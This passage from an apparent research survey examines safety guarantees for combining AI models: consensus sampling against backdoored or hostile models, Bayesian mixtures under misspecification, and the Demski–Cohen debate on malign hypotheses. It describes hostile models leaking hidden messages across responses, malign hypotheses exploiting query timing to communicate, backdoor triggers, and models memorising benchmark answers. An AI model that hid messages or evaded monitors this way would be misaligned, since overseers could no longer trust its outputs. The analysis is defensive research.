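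Combining the models can then make an unsafe output more likely. Suppose each of the five gives a probability of 0.2 to the same unsafe output and spreads the other 0.8 over safe outputs that no other model would give. The algorithm can return only the unsafe output, because it is the only one the models share. Given ten attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for a single model picked at random.

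Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, can come close to this case because some work on many models. Kalai says that today's models may have a 5 per cent chance of being jailbroken, and that a bound of ten times that is not very useful. The method works better against backdoors. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in at least three of the models to get an unsafe answer out of a pool with k = 5 and s = 3.

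For the same reason, the theorem guarantees little about ordinary accuracy. If "unsafe" means "wrong" and the best models are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the bound with R = 10 is 50 per cent. Models also share many of their mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four-model panels agreed unanimously on questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, they were right only 77 per cent of the time.

### Different safe models on different prompts

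The proof treats each prompt separately, so the safest s models can differ between prompts. Suppose there are five models and five kinds of prompt. Models 1 and 2 are unsafe on the first kind, 2 and 3 on the second, 3 and 4 on the third, 4 and 5 on the fourth, and 5 and 1 on the fifth. Every model is unsafe on two of the five kinds, so an elimination scheme that detected these failures would eventually remove all five. But three models are safe on any given prompt, which is enough for the theorem with s = 3.

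This is a large improvement over realizability, but the designers still have to choose s. Kalai and colleagues say that the assumption of s safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". If only two of the five models are safe on some prompt, the bound for s = 3 includes the risk of a third, unsafe model and may exceed 1.

The risk also adds up over repeated use. A limit of one in 100,000 per prompt still allows one unsafe output on average over 100,000 prompts. Secret messages can also build up across responses. In effect, the hostile models can only choose among R answers that safe models might have produced, or make the system abstain, and a choice among these R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 10 this is about 3.5 bits per response, but a thousand responses could carry about 3,460 bits, enough for a paragraph of text.

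### Overlap and abstention

Each attempt returns an answer with probability Z, the sum of m(y) over all outputs. The system abstains only if all R attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. With Z = 0.3 and R = 10, this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

Z measures how much the models overlap. For two models and s = 1, Z is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each output. If one model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with 0.3, and the other "yes" with 0.4 and "no" with 0.6, then Z is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Z ranges from 0 for models with no outputs in common to 1 for identical models.

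Hostile models can lower Z by giving every sensible answer a probability of zero. If s is at most half of k, they can make the system abstain every time, although the limit on risk still holds. If most of the models are safe, there is a limit to how far hostile ones can lower Z. For k = 5 and s = 3, at least one of the three safe models is always among the three that give y the lowest probabilities, so the third-smallest probability is never below the lowest that the safe models give. Z is therefore at least a third of the overlap among the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any of them gives. If that overlap is 0.3, Z is at least 0.1, and ten attempts end in abstention at most 35 per cent of the time. Getting this below 1 per cent takes 44 attempts, which raises the limit on risk from 10 to 44 times the average risk of the safe models.

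Even harmless language models may overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, who devised a similar sampling method for copyright protection and found little overlap between models trained in the same way. Long responses reduce the overlap further. Suppose that at every word two models share nine-tenths of their probability, and each puts the remaining tenth on words the other never uses. After 100 words the overlap is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, and ten attempts almost always end in abstention. Real models may overlap more, since a model tends to continue the punctuation style a response began with, even if it would usually start with a different one.

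More attempts would reduce abstention, but the risk could rise to as much as 1/Z times the average risk of the safest s models. In the example of the 100-word responses, 1/Z is 38,000, which could turn a risk of one in a million into nearly 4 per cent. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee a smaller factor than 1/Z. They also prove that no other rule can guarantee a lower risk without abstaining more often.

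The remaining option is to increase the overlap. Short, constrained answers help, and the reviewer's four classes (allow, warn, refer and refuse) would suit the method much better than an essay. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest building every candidate around the same small model, which is too weak to hide anything dangerous. Different large models would give it short hints or check its finished answers. Kalai and colleagues leave how well this works to later research.

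Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tried consensus sampling on language models they had fine-tuned. They taught two models to end every response with a joke and to begin it with a prefix, "Eagle:" for one model and "Topaz:" for the other. The prefixes stood for unwanted behavior that comes from a single source of training data. The system abstained on all 64 requests, as one would expect when neither model would begin a response with the other's prefix. In a second experiment, some models had learned to give bad medical advice, and the system returned almost no medical answers. In a third, the models had picked up a hidden preference for pandas or eagles from lists of numbers. The system rarely abstained, but it kept more of the preference than another rule the researchers tested.

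### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, propose a version that never abstains. They call it Reliable Consensus Sampling. It makes the same R attempts but keeps a record of the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it enters a second phase:

1. Take the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if R is smaller than s.
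2. For each, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the models give it.
3. Return the output with the largest total.

When fewer than half of the models in a pool are unsafe, the theorem limits the risk to k times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible term. The proof first shows, correctly, that the risk is at most R times that average, plus (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the second phase returns something unsafe. This bound gives the theorem only if R is large enough to make (1 − Z)^R negligible but no larger than k.

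These two requirements conflict when the pool has a fixed size. With five models and Z = 0.3, R can be at most 5, so (1 − Z)^R can't fall below about 17 per cent. Reducing it to less than one in a million takes 39 attempts, and so at least 39 models. If Z = 0.01, it takes 1,375 attempts and at least as many models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* avoids an outright contradiction by letting the number of models grow in proportion to R. But Z can then change with the size of the pool, and the proof's only claim about Z is that it is above zero. If Z shrinks like 1/R as the pool grows, (1 − Z)^R stays near 37 per cent however large R becomes. The argument that Z is above zero is also incomplete. It relies on some output having positive probability under a certain number of models, namely s minus the number of unsafe ones. For k = 5 and s = 3 that number is one, but Z is above zero only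 if at least three of the five models give the same output positive probability.

The difficulty extends beyond one proof to any rule that must return one of the models' answers. Suppose three models each give a different answer with probability 1, and one of them is hostile. The rule must return at least one of the three answers at least a third of the time. If that answer is the hostile model's, the system's risk is at least a third, although the two safe models have a risk of zero. The rule cannot avoid this without information about which model is hostile, whereas consensus sampling would abstain.

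The second phase can even do worse than a random choice. Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 2, and the hostile model always gives the same unsafe output. Each safe model gives that output a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over its own list of 100 safe outputs. The two lists share only one output. Z is then about 0.005, so both attempts fail 99 per cent of the time.

In the second phase, the system compares the largest probability that any model gives to each rejected output. This is 1 for the unsafe output and about 0.01 for a safe one, so the system picks the unsafe output whenever it has drawn it at least once. The overall risk is about 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for picking a model at random and at most two in a million for consensus sampling. A third attempt raises the risk to about 70 per cent because the hostile model has another chance to be drawn.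 Adding up the largest probabilities favors outputs to which a few models give high probability, and consensus sampling was designed to remove that influence.

Cui and colleagues nevertheless report much better results for their method. They built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, then perturbed those probabilities to simulate the unsafe models. Over 8,000 repetitions, the "safe rate" averaged 77.4 per cent for their method and 12.6 per cent for consensus sampling. This rate is the share of requests that a safe model answered, so every abstention lowers it. Subtracting both the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100 per cent gives the share that an unsafe model answered.

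| Unsafe models | Method | Abstained | Safe model answered | Unsafe model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 71.79% | 20.39% | 7.82% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable version | 0% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 72.52% | 15.83% | 11.65% |
| Half | Reliable version | 0% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 82.95% | 1.45% | 15.60% |
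| Colluding | Reliable version | 0% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

Among the requests that received an answer, the reliable version did better, especially against colluding models. But unsafe models answered about twice as many requests in total, both when fewer than half of the models were unsafe and when the unsafe models colluded. The measure also has little to do with the theorem, which limits how often the content of an answer is unsafe. An answer from a hostile model may be harmless, particularly if several safe models would have given it too. Cui and colleagues still claim a theoretical guarantee of controllable risk in the abstract of the version published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

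### Agreement word by word

Narang and colleagues also reduce abstention by looking for agreement at each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of waiting for a complete response. Their simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then rescales these values to add up to one. In the experiment with the two prefixes, this rule kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and never produced a prefix. A new model trained on responses generated this way kept the joke in 301 and also produced no prefixes. Using it requires running only one model instead of two.

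But the rescaling weakens the protection. In the example where two models share nine-tenths of their probability at every word, it multiplies the probability of each shared word by 1/0.9. Over 100 words, the probability grows by a factor of about 38,000, the same as the 1/Z ceiling for consensus sampling with unlimited attempts. Checking each word therefore avoids abstention, but the limit that Kalai and colleagues proved still applies.

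A second rule starts from the base model from which all the candidates were fine-tuned. It changes the base model's probability for a token only if every fine-tuned model has moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. Narang and colleagues tested it with four models that had all learned to classify users' requests, up to three of which had also learned to give bad medical advice. A model trained on the resulting answers classified about 87 per cent of requests correctly, against 66 per cent for the base model, and gave bad advice in at most 5 per cent of its medical answers. But where the fine-tuned models disagree on the direction, the rule keeps the base model's probability, so it still depends on that one model being trustworthy.

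Requiring all the models to agree can also remove useful behavior. When only three of four models had learned to add the joke, the minimum rule never produced it in 128 responses. A quorum rule, which uses the third-highest probability instead of the lowest, restored it in 104. But the quorum rule can also let harmful behavior through, even when fewer than three models have learned it. With one, two and three bad medical advisers among the four models, it gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80.

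The designers must therefore set the quorum above the number of models that share any one fault, but no higher than the number that share the useful skill. To do this, they need to know where the models came from. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several independent sources to create a false consensus. They did not test sources that adapt their data to the rule.

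## The view that no candidate is ever exactly right

The fifth view is that no pool contains a faithful predictor, because every candidate is simpler than the person or the world it describes. Demski uses his own brain as an example. Even if his behavior were completely deterministic and a copy of him had to get only 100 neurons right, each with ten meaningfully different settings, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible copies to consider. If a pool of that size is infeasible, the practical question is how a Bayesian mixture behaves when all its candidates are wrong.

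### What the mixture still guarantees

The limit on the mixture's regret in log loss holds whatever the truth is. Extending the earlier example shows why. Two equally weighted candidates gave the true answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so the mixture gave it 0.6, and the weights moved to 0.75 and 0.25. If the candidates give the true answer to a second question probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture gives that answer 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Its probability for the two answers together is then 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21.

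The candidates' own probabilities for the pair are 0.18 and 0.24, and their average is also 0.21. The two figures always match, because updating multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to each observed answer. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of answers is therefore the average of the candidates' probabilities for that sequence, weighted by their prior weights.

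Such an average is at least as large as any one of its terms. If a candidate has prior weight w and gives the sequence probability P, the mixture gives the sequence at least w × P. In log loss this becomes

mixture's total loss ≤ candidate's total loss + log₂(1/w).

A candidate with a prior weight of one in a million thus adds at most about 20 bits, no matter how many questions follow. The derivation uses only arithmetic, so it holds for every sequence of answers, even one that an adversary picks. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, credit the statistician Andrew Barron with a version for expected losses and stress that it holds even if the pool is completely wrong.

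But the bound limits only the total log loss, and the weight can still end up on poor candidates.

### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

Grünwald and van Ommen illustrate the problem with a pool of two candidates that have equal prior weight. The coin is fair, but one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every flip and the other gives it 0.2. The two are equally far from the truth, so sensible weights would stay near one half each.

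Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 candidate by four, and each tail divides them by four. The odds therefore depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which follows a random walk. After 100 flips the surplus has a standard deviation of ten. A surplus of ten gives odds of 4¹⁰, or slightly more than a million to one, and about 37 per cent of runs end with odds at least that lopsided for one candidate or the other. The median is about 4,000 to one, which is still near-certainty, even though the data contain no information about which candidate is better.

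If the coin came up heads 80 per cent of the time, a million-to-one lead for the 0.8 candidate would be trustworthy, because it would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of ever shrinking back to even odds. With the fair coin, the lead is certain to disappear eventually, and the other candidate has a slightly better than even chance of going ahead within the next 300 flips.

The loss bound holds throughout. In a run with 55 heads and 45 tails, the 0.8 candidate loses about 122 bits and the mixture about 123. A predictor that always assigned heads a probability of 50 per cent would have lost 100. The mixture began with that same prediction, because 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5 under equal weights, and updating made its predictions worse.

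When one candidate is better than the others, the mixture converges on it, but more slowly than it would if that candidate were exactly right. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.6. After 50 flips, the 0.2 candidate is still level with or ahead of the 0.8 candidate in about 10 per cent of runs. If the chance were 0.8, that would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 runs.

Adding every value between 0.2 and 0.8 to the pool would fix the problem in this example. Grünwald and van Ommen say that adding intermediate values is not enough in larger problems. To learn as fast as it would with a correct pool, the mixture generally needs the pool to contain every possible average of its members' distributions, which is impractical even for ordinary regression.

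### Closest on average

The usual reassurance is that, with enough data, a mixture settles on the best candidates available. The statistician Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966 for independent draws from a fixed distribution. The best candidates are those closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is a candidate's expected log loss minus that of the true distribution. In a finite pool, if one candidate's expected loss is g bits per question lower than another's, its odds relative to the other grow roughly as 2^(gn) after n questions.

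Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the theory in 2006. The difficulties arise with infinite pools. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the strongest theorems of this type require substantially stronger conditions than those for a correct pool.

Even when the mixture does converge, relative entropy is an average over the questions that happened to come up. Suppose that a reviewer sorts requests, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that two candidates give the reviewer's actual answer these probabilities:

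| | Ordinary requests | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Candidate B | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Candidate A gains about 0.015 bits on candidate B with each ordinary request and loses about 6.5 bits with each dangerous one. Over 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, it finishes about 84 bits ahead, so its weight is about 2⁸⁴ times candidate B's. The mixture has correctly put nearly all its weight on the closest candidate, but that candidate is nearly always wrong about dangerous requests. Unlike faithfulness, closeness depends on the mix of requests, and candidate B would be the closest if more than about 0.23 per cent of them were dangerous.

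Demski likewise warns that a prior can be nearly optimal for predicting and still be unsafe to act on.

### When the weight goes to bad candidates

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, the weight takes a long time to shift to the closest candidate. The task is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The simplest model uses no inputs, the next uses one, and so on up to 50. All of them assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

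Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in two ways. In the correct-model version, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. In the wrong-model version, each data point independently has a 50% chance of being "easy", meaning that every input and the outcome are exactly zero. The other points follow the same rule as before, but their noise has a variance of 1/20, which keeps the average variance at 1/40.

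The pool is wrong only about the noise. One candidate, which uses four inputs and assumes a variance of 1/40, contains the true relationship between inputs and outcome. That candidate is the closest to the true distribution in relative entropy, has the lowest squared error, and correctly estimates the average size of its errors.

Bayesian updating performed excellently on all the measures with the correct model. With the wrong one, it put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs, and its predictions were overconfident. Its average squared error was about three times that of the best candidate until about 100 data points were in. It eventually recovered, but allowing 100 inputs instead of 50 delayed the recovery considerably, whereas the extra inputs made no visible difference with the correct model. This counts against enlarging the pool as a strategy when no candidate is exactly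 right.

The cause is a side effect of mixing, which is easier to see in a variant of the experiment that fits curves instead of weighted sums. The easy points all lie at the same place, and the mixture learns to predict the outcome there with very little spread. This lowers its log loss a great deal on half of the data and raises it by less on the other half, where its predictions are poor. The average of many bad candidates can therefore beat the best single candidate in log loss, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. After about 90 points in one run, the mixture led the best candidate by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the mixture's own assumptions.

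The mixture's loss was well within the bound even though the weight was on candidates that were bad at the task. For a single candidate in this pool, low log loss implies low squared error, but this doesn't hold for a mixture of them. The mixture's good total score therefore doesn't justify treating a candidate's weight as a sign of its quality, as an imitator's "top set" does.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their example as "evilly chosen". In the published version (2017), they add that experiments with finite pools cannot prove that the mixture would never recover in an infinite pool, although theirs strongly suggest that it would not. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved permanent failure for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen also mention several real data sets on which their proposed remedy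 substantially outperformed standard updating.

### Learning more slowly

The remedy is to change the weights less after each observation. The modified rule multiplies a candidate's weight by p^η rather than p, where p is the probability the candidate gave to the true answer and η (eta) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the weights never change. In the coin example, a surplus of ten heads gives odds of a million to one at η = 1 but only four to one at η = 0.1.

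The right η depends on how the pool is wrong, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data with a method called SafeBayes:

1. Take a list of possible rates, for instance from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. At each point, work out the log loss of every candidate and average these losses using the current weights.
3. Add up the averages, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

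The second step averages the candidates' losses instead of taking the loss of their averaged prediction. For a fair coin and equal weights on 0.8 and 0.2, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and loses one bit, while the two candidates' losses average 1.32 bits. Mixing cannot bring this average below the loss of the best candidate, so the average is low only if most of the weight is on candidates that are good individually. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion fails because that criterion uses the log loss of the averaged prediction, which can be low even when the individual candidates predict badly.

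In the wrong-model experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as in the correct-model version to reach the same accuracy. Even a good method would be expected to need that much, since half of the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard updating in the main experiment.

A lower rate also loosens the loss bound by increasing the extra term from log₂(1/w) to log₂(1/w)/η. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 and η = 0.4, that term is 25 bits instead of 10. The theorem behind SafeBayes assumes independent draws from one distribution and a limit on how much the candidates' probabilities can differ. It guarantees convergence only to the closest candidate, so candidate A in the reviewer example would still win. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by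 misspecification.

### Demski and Cohen on whether there is a best candidate

Demski and Cohen discuss the same instability in the comments on Demski's post. Cohen's safety proof requires the true policy to stay in the imitator's top set. Cohen suggests that even if no realistic hypothesis is exactly right, one benign hypothesis will be the best of the realistic ones, and the argument can be about that one. Demski replies that assuming a single best hypothesis amounts to assuming realizability, since without realizability the leading hypothesis can keep changing forever.

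His example is a learner that imitates a woman named Sally, who has many small preferences that nobody could infer from one another. A benign hypothesis, Ted, correctly models her feelings about flowers, while a malign one, Jerry, correctly models her feelings about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life. If Jerry gives her actual choices a probability of 0.9 and Ted gives them 0.5, twenty such choices reduce Ted's weight relative to Jerry's by a factor of about 127,000. Ted's predictions may improve quickly after that, but Ted may already have fallen out of the top set, leaving only malign hypotheses to agree with one another.

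Cohen's main answer is that gaps in knowledge affect benign and malign hypotheses alike. If there is a malign hypothesis that accounts for butter, there should also be a benign one that does. As long as the two make the same predictions, their relative weight depends only on their priors. He also argues that over a finite period some hypothesis will be the best at the end, and a low enough threshold α would have kept it in the top set throughout. Finally, he adds that an intelligent system can generate new hypotheses as it goes, including one that combines what is known about flowers and butter.

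The fair coin shows that Demski is right about the mathematics. Suppose that Cohen's imitator has the 0.8 and 0.2 candidates in its pool and that a person chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin. While both candidates are in the top set, the imitator takes each action with probability 0.2 and queries with probability 0.6. If α is 1/1,000, the imitator removes a candidate once the person has chosen one action five more times than the other, which takes 25 queries on average. With only one candidate left, there is no disagreement to trigger a query, so the imitator receives no more data and the mistake becomes permanent. Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁴ raises the average to 576 queries, but the outcome is the same.

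This also weakens Cohen's reply about finite periods. For any finite period, some α would have been low enough, but the designers have to choose α in advance. Over 10,000 coin flips, a candidate can easily fall behind by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, and later take the lead. An α below 10⁻⁶⁰ would admit nearly every hypothesis anyone could think of, so the imitator would query almost all the time.

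His point about benign counterparts is much stronger. For safety, the benign hypothesis only has to stay in the top set and give no probability to catastrophic actions, even if it is wrong about Sally. If a malign hypothesis holds most of the weight and its benign counterpart has a thousandth as much, a threshold of one in 10,000 keeps the counterpart in the set, whatever else either of them gets wrong. The threshold has to be lower if many malign hypotheses share the weight. With a thousand of equal weight, each counterpart would hold only about a millionth of the total.

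The argument thus replaces the assumption that one candidate is exactly right with the assumption that each dangerous candidate has a benign counterpart of comparable weight. This is an improvement, but it is still an assumption about the pool. Cohen makes the argument for a search through all reasonable models, and he grants that a more efficient way of generating hypotheses might find the malign version and miss the benign one. Demski says this way of thinking about the problem is new to him and asks Cohen to explain the argument in more detail.

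Two other disagreements concern the human. Cohen's theory assumes that how the computer operates doesn't affect the behavior of the person it imitates, but Demski doubts that one can ignore this influence. Demski also thinks control over the timing of queries is a worse problem than realizability, because malign hypotheses could use it to communicate with the outside world. Cohen replies that a malign hypothesis can force a query only once before its wrong prediction removes it, and that picking one moment out of a million conveys only about 20 bits. He doesn't think that few could be dangerous. Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel, and neither persuades the other.

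### Hypotheses that leave parts of the world open

Demski believes that two newer theories, infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, handle the lack of a true hypothesis better, although he remains wary of consensus schemes for other reasons. Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and it counts as true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set.

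One hypothesis about the reviewer might be that the reviewer refuses every request containing a home address. The set contains every distribution in which this holds, however the reviewer treats other requests. An ordinary candidate that got the addresses right would still be unfaithful if it misjudged a single request about something else. The set-valued hypothesis can't make that mistake, because it doesn't constrain how the reviewer treats other requests.

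The system then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a query has a loss of 0.1. For a request with a home address, the system refuses, with an expected loss of zero. For any other request, the set allows all four answers. Even a random guess could be wrong three-quarters of the time, so the system queries. The hypothesis leads it to abstain without a separate rule about disagreement.

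Learning starts from many such hypotheses. If any of them is true, the system's long-run average performance should be at least as good as that hypothesis guarantees. This is close to the bounds from partial explanations that Bengio and colleagues hope to find for their guardrail. Updating is more complicated than in a Bayesian mixture. If the system updated each distribution in the set separately, its worst case could change partway through, and it might abandon a plan that had been the best at the start. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by also keeping track of the payoffs expected under each distribution in situations that did not arise.

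Appel and Kosoy turned the promise into regret bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Each model assigns a convex set of distributions to every decision, and on each round an adversary that knows the past picks one distribution from the set. The bounds cover problems such as choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs have a linear structure. The paper does not address how much computation the learner would need.

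The largest gap in applying this approach to a choice among predictors is how to obtain the sets. A trained predictor outputs one distribution for every question, so somebody would have to decide which of its predictions to keep and which to leave open. A partial claim can also be false. If the reviewer once allows a request with a home address, the hypothesis above is false, although a looser one ("refuses at least 99 per cent") might be true. Regret is still a total, so the learner can make serious errors before it finds a true hypothesis.

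### Prices that no trader can exploit for long

Logical induction allows partial knowledge in another way. Scott Garrabrant, Taylor and three colleagues introduced it in a 2016 paper of that name to explain how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A contract on a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent.

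The traders are computer programs that run in reasonable time and decide what to buy and sell at each day's prices. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by describing an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm takes a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can earn at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true.

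Unlike a candidate in a Bayesian mixture, a trader doesn't have to bet on everything. Ted loses weight in the mixture on every question about butter, but a trader that can predict only Sally's preferences about flowers can stay out of the butter market and lose nothing. Suppose that flower contracts sell at 0.5 and that this trader is right 90 per cent of the time. If it stakes 80 per cent of its money on each bet, its wealth after 20 bets will typically have grown by a factor of about 1,600. This growth can't continue forever, so the prices of flower contracts have to move toward the trader's predictions. Many specialists can shape prices in this way, and none of them needs to be right about all of Sally's preferences.

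Demski accepts that logical induction avoids the realizability assumption, but he says it requires an unrealistic amount of computation. Its central guarantees also concern the long run and set no useful limit on how long a particular price may stay wrong. The market learns from whatever truths a separate process reveals and has no rule for choosing which questions to put to a human, which is a further difficulty for a system that has to imitate a trusted source.

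The guarantee doesn't rule out badly timed errors either. A hostile trader could build up wealth on trivial questions, much as Christiano's predictor collects points for foreseeing trivial details. It could then spend all of that wealth on moving the price of one important contract. The trader would lose the money once the truth came out, but the system might already have acted on the price.

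## Whether tests or inspection can show that the pool contains a faithful predictor

If designers could check whether a pool contains a faithful predictor, they would know when the unanimity rule and Cohen's imitator are safe to use, and when they have to settle for a weaker guarantee. They could test the candidates on questions with known answers or examine how the candidates work. Tests can prove that a faithful predictor is missing, but showing that one is present is much harder.

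### Ten million correct answers

As in the rule of Li and colleagues, if every candidate is eliminated, the pool contained no faithful predictor, provided that candidates have to match the source exactly and every reference answer is correct. Proving this takes at most N well-chosen questions, one for each candidate. If the answers are yes or no, some of the questions must be ones on which all the remaining candidates agree.

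A test that covers only the questions already asked cannot prove that the pool contains a faithful predictor. Some learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming a teacher who can say whether a candidate matches the target everywhere. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) describes the computer scientist Dana Angluin's finding that when random samples replace the teacher, the conclusion becomes the statistical one that the candidate is "probably approximately correct" (PAC).

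The number of samples needed can be calculated from ε, the highest error rate the designers will accept, and δ, the accepted chance that a worse candidate passes.

- A candidate with an error rate above ε gets n independent random questions right with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
- The pool has at most N such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets through is below N × e^(−εn).
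- This is no more than δ if n is at least (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = one in a million, the sum is (6.9 + 3.0) × 1,000,000, or about 9.9 million answers. Christiano's busy human, who answers one question a day, would need 27,000 years. A smaller pool would not help much, since even a single candidate requires 3 million answers. A pool of a million candidates requires 16.8 million answers.

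A candidate that passes its tests may still not be faithful. If it gets one question in a million wrong and answers 100,000 questions a day, it will give one wrong answer every ten days on average.

Two candidates can also be so similar that no realistic number of random tests separates them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a pair of logical formulas that take a string of zeros and ones as input. The first outputs 1 when the last two digits are both 1. The second also outputs 1 when every digit except the last is 1. They differ on a single input, a string of ones followed by a zero. With 40 digits, the chance that 9.9 million random tests include that input is about one in 110,000. If the source follows the first formula, a pool containing that formula has a faithful member and a pool containing only the second does not,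 but the two pools will almost certainly produce identical test results.

Like closeness in relative entropy, a low error rate holds only for the mix of questions tested. If one test question in ten million is about a new type of fraud, a candidate that gets only those questions wrong is well within the limit. But it will be wrong 10 per cent of the time if that fraud later accounts for a tenth of all questions.

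### When the answer key is wrong

The calculation assumes that the reference answers contain no mistakes. If one in a million is wrong, a faithful candidate has only about a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 9.9 million questions. For a 95 per cent chance of survival, the error rate would have to be below one in 190 million. If the reference answers are less accurate than that, an empty pool does not prove that no candidate was faithful.

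Software benchmarks show how far real answer keys are from that standard. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a further review of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

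The audit found 82 flawed problems, which make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests require details that the problem never mentions. One problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, so they fail a correct solution that gives the function another name. If every flawed problem rejected a faithful candidate, an elimination rule that took the problems in random order would remove that candidate after about six problems on average.

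A flawed answer key also favors candidates that have seen it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. An elimination rule would keep a model that remembered such details and remove one that programmed better but did not remember them.

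OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) to be broken, and engineers in a separate review put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets incomplete solutions pass and so lets unfaithful candidates survive. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent although only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, so models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark.

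These tests are programs that stand in for a person's judgment. When the trusted source answers the questions directly, nobody has to write such tests, but the source can still make mistakes. If the mistakes are random, more data can make up for them. Angluin and Philip Laird showed in 1988 that learning from yes-or-no answers, each wrong with probability η, takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples as learning from correct answers. For η = 10 per cent that is about 1.6 times, provided that the system no longer removes a candidate at its first conflict. But a faulty benchmark test rejects the same correct solution every time, so its errors are not random and running it again does not expose them.

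### Estimating the best error without finding the best candidate

Testing candidates one by one works only if somebody can list them. A neural network architecture defines a pool with a candidate for every possible setting of its weights, and finding the best one requires training. For some simpler pools, researchers can estimate the best candidate's error with less data than they would need to find that candidate. If the estimate is clearly above zero, the pool has no faithful member.

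Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, estimate how well the best linear function would predict without finding that function. A linear function predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Finding the best weights takes a number of examples proportional to d, but estimating how much of the variation in the answers they would explain can take only about √d. Kong and Valiant suggest using this in medical research. With 20,000 genes as inputs, √d is about 141, so researchers might learn from a few hundred patients whether a linear predictor of a disease is worth pursuing, though building it would take data on many more.

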